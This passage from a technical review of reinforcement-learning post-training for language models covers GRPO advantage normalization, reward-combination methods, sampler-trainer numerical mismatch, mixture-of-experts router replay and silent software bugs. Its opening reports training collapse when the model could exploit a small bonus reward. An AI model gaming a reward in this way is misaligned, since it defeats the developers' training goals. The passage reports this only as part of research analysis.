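Most of these variants had one run each, and an average over six evaluations typically varies by about three points, so the last two rows are effectively equal. The collapse is well established, since it happened in 11 runs with different model sizes, group sizes and coefficients. The collapse required a bonus that the agent could exploit. When Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers that varied as much, success fell to 23.4% but did not get stuck at zero.

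These results show a limit of the curvature argument, which justifies a larger step if a small standard deviation means that the model's success rate is close to 0 or 1. In a failed group with a bonus, a small standard deviation only means that the bonus is small.

### When normalization undoes a change to the reward

Normalization can also weaken or cancel rewards that developers add on purpose. Liu and colleagues studied training with several rewards added together. Suppose each group has two answers, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, so an answer that meets both requirements gets no larger an advantage than one that meets only one.

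Leaving out the division restores that difference, but it did not solve the problem when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Without the division, the model improved on correctness but did not reliably learn the format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward, with a range six times as wide, outweighed the format reward, which would be the old scale problem again.

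Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sum over the batch. In the tool-calling experiment, models trained with GDPO learned both requirements better than those trained with GRPO. On competition math with a length limit, their accuracy was up to 6.3 points higher. The batch-wide step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and training occasionally failed without it.

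Separate normalization suits rewards of similar importance. It is riskier for a small bonus because it puts the bonus on the same scale as the other rewards. In Wang's experiments, a similar method with a cap on the bonus prevented collapse but still did worse than training without the bonus.

Rewards for diversity can disappear before the division even takes place. Suppose a prompt has two answers and both get a bonus for being different from each other. The bonus raises the group's mean by as much as it raises each reward, so subtracting the mean removes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that for a bonus based on comparing pairs, GRPO keeps only

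(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of the intended weight, where K is the number of answers. That is zero for two answers, a third for four and 43% for eight.

They tested this on survey questions where the model should match the spread of answers in a given country. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model had a squared error of 0.20. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the error to 0.49 by nearly always choosing the most popular answer, and dividing by the standard deviation gave 0.51. Their correction, which credits each answer for how much it changes the group's mean reward, cut the error to 0.08. A larger coefficient can also compensate when the bonus is simple and there are more than two answers per question. No coefficient fully corrects the problem when the reward multiplies quality by diversity, as Li and colleagues' does.

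The clearest case of cancellation involves sharpening, in which RL concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. Matrenok and colleagues reduce it by changing the reward for each prompt. They prove that maximizing pass@k with a KL penalty has the same best policy as ordinary training in which the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by

k (1 − p*)^(k−1)

Here p* is the best policy's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.05 when p* is 20% and 0.004 when p* is 90%. Because only the ratio of reward to β matters, a developer could strengthen the KL penalty on easy problems instead of shrinking their reward.

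The multipliers are estimated from 30 answers per problem, sampled from the starting model before training. In the paper's tests on the 2026 AIME competition, training with k above 1 usually lowered single-attempt accuracy somewhat, but it did better than ordinary training when the model had many attempts. The estimates can be rough. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, a problem that the starting model never solved in 30 attempts gets a multiplier of 4, while one it solved once gets 0.36.

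Standard GRPO cancels this adjustment. Every answer to a prompt has the same multiplier a, so

(aR − a · mean(R)) / (a · std(R)) = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

The developer can keep the adjustment by multiplying the advantages after normalization, leaving out the division, or changing the KL coefficient for each prompt.

### Which divisor suits which reward

Dividing by the group's standard deviation works best when all differences in reward are real and equally important, as with a reliable checker. With other rewards, it can magnify differences that should stay small.

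| Reward | Suitable treatment after subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, from a reliable checker | Group's standard deviation, especially if many problems are partly solved. Leaving it out often costs little. |
| Noisy score from a reward model | No division, so that small errors stay small |
| Graded score with meaningful gaps | No division, or the same fixed divisor for every prompt |
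| Main reward with a small bonus | No division by the group's standard deviation |
| Several rewards of similar importance | Separate normalization of each, then of the sum over the batch |
| Reward with a multiplier for each prompt | No division, or the multiplier applied after it |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves the differences between prompts, although multiplying all rewards by ten still has no effect. In a batch with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bonus of 0.01 from the earlier example would give an advantage of about 0.03 instead of 2.65. If every answer in the batch fails, the bonus is amplified again because it supplies all the variation. *Part I*, the comparison of popular RL techniques, found that a batch-wide divisor worked well as part of a simple recipe. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses one because its groups vary in size, and the largest groups might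 otherwise dominate the update.

Without a divisor, the reward's original scale affects the gradient again, but this causes less trouble than it did for robots, because there is no critic whose training it could disrupt and Adam-type optimizers largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient. With a KL penalty, however, the developer again has to choose β to match the size of the reward.

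## Training collapses caused by software and numerical mismatch

A training run can fail even with a well-chosen reward, critic and divisor if the software computes the wrong probabilities. These errors can make entropy fall, gradients grow or reward collapse, as the failures known from deep RL do. Training simulated robots usually avoids this problem because their policies are small enough for one program to both choose actions and compute updates.

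### How one model gets two sets of probabilities

Most language-model training uses two programs, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang (the sampler) and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron (the trainer). The trainer computes the updates, and the software then copies the new weights to the sampler.

Even with identical weights, the sampler and the trainer can compute different results, because computers round their results and this makes the order of additions matter. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example with 4-bit numbers. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3, but adding 0.5 to 2 gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. The sampler writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole answer at once, so they often add in different orders. The order can also depend on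 how many other answers the sampler is working on.

These differences build up from layer to layer. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that always chose its most likely token. The sampler produced "The problem states that", but the trainer assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break after "states". At most other positions in the sentence, the sampler's and trainer's probabilities were almost identical.

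So even new answers are slightly off-policy, because the policy that generates them differs from the one being trained. PPO's probability ratio doesn't measure this difference if the trainer computes both the numerator and the denominator.

### Why tiny differences add up

Suppose every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At one position, the trainer gives a token a probability of 50% and the sampler gives it 51%. The average update to the token's logit is proportional to 0.51 − 0.50, which raises the trainer's probability toward the sampler's. The sampler then receives the new weights, and if its rounding error again favors the token, the next update raises the token's probability further.

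Marek and Ryabinin describe this with the identity

E_q[R s] = E_q[R] · E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

where q is the sampler's distribution, R is the reward or advantage, and s is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token. The covariance is the learning signal. The first term, which they call drift, vanishes if the two engines agree. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because some partial answers are more likely to succeed than others.

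The paper's remedy, score centering, subtracts E_q[s] from each token's gradient. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an ordinary policy gradient trained stably with an 8-bit sampler and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler also stored its attention cache in 4 bits, the ordinary method collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52%.

With a smaller model, PPO and DAPO did not collapse when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but they did when it used 8-bit integers. Clipping therefore helped with old data, the problem it was designed for, but not with rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch unusually severe to produce collapses in short runs, so these results are weak evidence of how often ordinary runs fail.

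### Removing the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the clearest evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse. It compares REINFORCE training runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differ only in the sampler. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

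The same problem occurred with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps and later to almost zero. The KL divergence between the current and previous policies, as computed by the trainer, looked normal throughout the first decline, so developers who monitored only that number would have missed the problem.

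Importance correction multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. A few tokens can have very large ratios, so developers usually cap the ratios. In the VeXact study, the method that came closest to the matched run used a cap and also discarded answers with a large total mismatch.

Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the low precision of BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in the older FP16 format. Switching to FP16 made training more stable across several algorithms and model families.

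*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that precision is not the whole explanation, and reports that FP16 did not prevent collapse in its own test. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mismatch rose sharply at around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. Most forms of importance correction only delayed the collapse, but cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low. The paper's remedy is to start lowering the learning rate after a sudden increase in answer length, which came well before the collapse.

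These findings are compatible. The VeXact experiments show that rounding differences can start a collapse, and the learning-rate experiments show that the size of those differences depends on how training changes the weights. Lowering the learning rate can therefore rescue a run without identifying the cause of the collapse.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are more fragile

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight per token. A router scores the experts and picks those with the highest scores. If the eighth and ninth experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap them, so a different expert processes the token.

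*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the training and inference engines on answers to 2,048 math problems. About 10% of routers chose different experts in the two engines, and 94% of tokens were sent to different experts in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

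Rollout routing replay records the sampler's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning. Replay cut the KL divergence to 0.00075. In one experiment, plain GRPO collapsed at step 60, after reaching an average of 62.2% on four math benchmarks. With replay, training stayed stable for all 180 steps and the average reached 71.8%.

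Other developers have had mixed results with router replay. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stable RL that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested two variants based on the old policy's routing, and neither improved stability satisfactorily. Replay also leaves some of the mismatch, because the chosen experts may still receive different inputs in the two engines (*Stale but Stable*, 2026).

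The remaining disagreements make importance correction harder. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found small, bounded differences in a model without experts, but occasional very large ones in a mixture-of-experts model. Exact correction removes the bias for each token, but in their analysis the rare large differences raised the upper bound on the gradient's error more than twentyfold. Capping the importance ratios limits this noise but brings back some of the bias.

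### Which safeguards stabilized the Qwen runs

Zheng and colleagues explain why both mismatch and old data matter. An answer's reward depends on the whole answer, so an exact correction would multiply the probability ratios of all its tokens. Most algorithms instead correct each token separately. If each ratio is 1 + δₜ, this relies on the approximation

∏(1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σ δₜ

which ignores products of the small differences δₜ. If all 1,000 tokens in an answer have a ratio of 1.0001, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If each ratio is 1.001, the product is 2.72 but the approximation gives only 2.00. Longer answers therefore need closer agreement between the sampler and the current policy.

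The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer, which made the mismatch large. The table shows which safeguards helped at each number of updates per batch.

| Updates per batch | Training method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance correction | Best performance and stability |
| 1 | No importance correction | Rapid collapse and a sharp fall in entropy |
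| 1 | Importance correction and replay of the sampler's experts | Smaller mismatch, but no gain in performance |
| 2 | Correction, clipping and replay of the trainer's experts | Better than replaying the sampler's experts |
| 4 or 8 | Correction, clipping and replay of the sampler's experts | Better than replaying the trainer's experts |

With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was missing. But replay trains the model with experts that its own router might not choose. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this drawback outweighs the benefit when the data is fresh.

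This conflicts with the large gains that Ma and colleagues found with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues point out that those runs lasted at most 180 steps and used a more precise sampler. The disagreement is unresolved because neither group reproduced the other's setup.

In the second row of the table, leaving out one numerical correction was enough to make entropy fall sharply. Entropy can also fall because rewards reinforce tokens that are already likely, so an entropy curve alone is not enough to identify the cause of a collapse.

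Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of one smaller base model, each on answers from a different teacher (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b), and all three ended up about equally good after RL. The teachers were all strong models, and the experiment did not vary how heavily each version was trained before RL. In the main experiments, stable runs also reached similar peak performance whether they made one or several updates per batch, which suggests that instability had held back the weaker runs.

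### Reproducing faults in smaller models

Repeating a failed run on a large model takes a lot of computing power, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, remove most of the experts and look for the same fault in the smaller model. They group experts by their router weights, how often they are active together and the inputs they receive, then keep the most frequently used expert from each group. Reducing DeepSeek-V3.2 from 256 to 16 experts per layer cut a training step from 427 processor-hours to 13.

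One experiment introduced two faults into Qwen3-30B-A3B and into a version of it with 48 of its 128 experts. The first fault reduced the precision of a number used to compute the sampler's log-probabilities. In both models, the gap between the engines shifted and the KL divergence rose. The second fault skipped the policy's updates, and reward largely stopped improving in both models.

The first result is more informative, because almost any model will stop improving if its weights never change. The smaller model was much weaker, solving 48.0% of grade-school math problems compared with 93.5% for the original, so it could develop learning failures of its own, such as having too few correct answers to learn from. Wang and colleagues count a fault as reproduced if the same measurements move in the same direction over time, even by different amounts. They knew which faults they had introduced,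 so the tests don't show that a small model can be used to identify an unknown one.

### Faults that produce no error message

Some software faults let training continue as if nothing were wrong. The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) collects such cases from one author's runs on one or a few GPUs and from public bug reports. These are individual cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

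In one case, the software failed to copy new weights to the sampler after resuming it from a memory-saving mode. The trainer kept updating the model while the sampler used the old version, so reward stayed flat. A reward function that returns no value can produce much the same symptom, because some software silently counts the missing value as zero.

In another bug, the software counts padding, the filler that makes all answers in a batch the same length, as part of the answer. If an answer lacks an end marker, its padding may be included in the loss and in the statistics used to normalize advantages. Verma considers this bug especially dangerous because it can distort a whole run without an error message.

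The explanations in such logs also need checking. Verma describes a model whose output collapsed into 256 tokens of garbage when every answer in a group earned the same reward. He argues that because the advantages were all zero, the KL penalty pushed the model toward a single repeated string. But a KL penalty is lowest when the model matches its reference, so it should pull the model back toward normal text. Something else, such as a numerical fault or a bad reference model, probably contributed.

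### Checks that separate the causes

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed training runs in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* and found that no single measurement reliably showed how close a run was to collapse. Verma recommends only a warning when entropy alone is low. His monitor stops the run if rewards also barely vary and performance on held-out problems has stopped improving.

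The table lists a suggested first check for each of four symptoms. "Matched engines" are a sampler and trainer that compute identical probabilities, as with VeXact.

| Symptom | Possible learning failure | Possible system fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling entropy | Rewards reinforce tokens that are already likely | The software leaves out importance correction | Restart from before the fall with matched engines. If entropy falls just as fast, suspect learning. |
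| Shrinking answers | A critic copied from a reward model misjudges unfinished answers | Padding counts as part of the answer | Recompute the loss without padding. If it doesn't change, compare the critic's predictions with actual rewards. |
| Rising gradients | Heavy SFT has made the model sensitive to small weight changes | The engines assign different probabilities or choose different experts | Track the share of tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. If it stays near zero, suspect learning. |
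| Flat reward | All answers to each prompt earn the same reward | New weights do not reach the sampler, or the trainer skips updates | See whether rewards vary within groups. If they do, test whether the sampler's probabilities for a fixed text change after an update. |

The link between padding and shorter answers is an inference from how the bug works. Some models use the same token for padding and for ending an answer. If an unfinished answer has a positive advantage and that token follows it, training would teach the model to stop there.

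The learning rate also affects the gap between the training and inference engines, so a growing gap doesn't prove that software caused the gradients to rise. Restarting with matched engines is a stronger test, but the restart has to use a checkpoint saved before the mismatch damaged the weights. Otherwise, the model may keep failing even after the engines agree.
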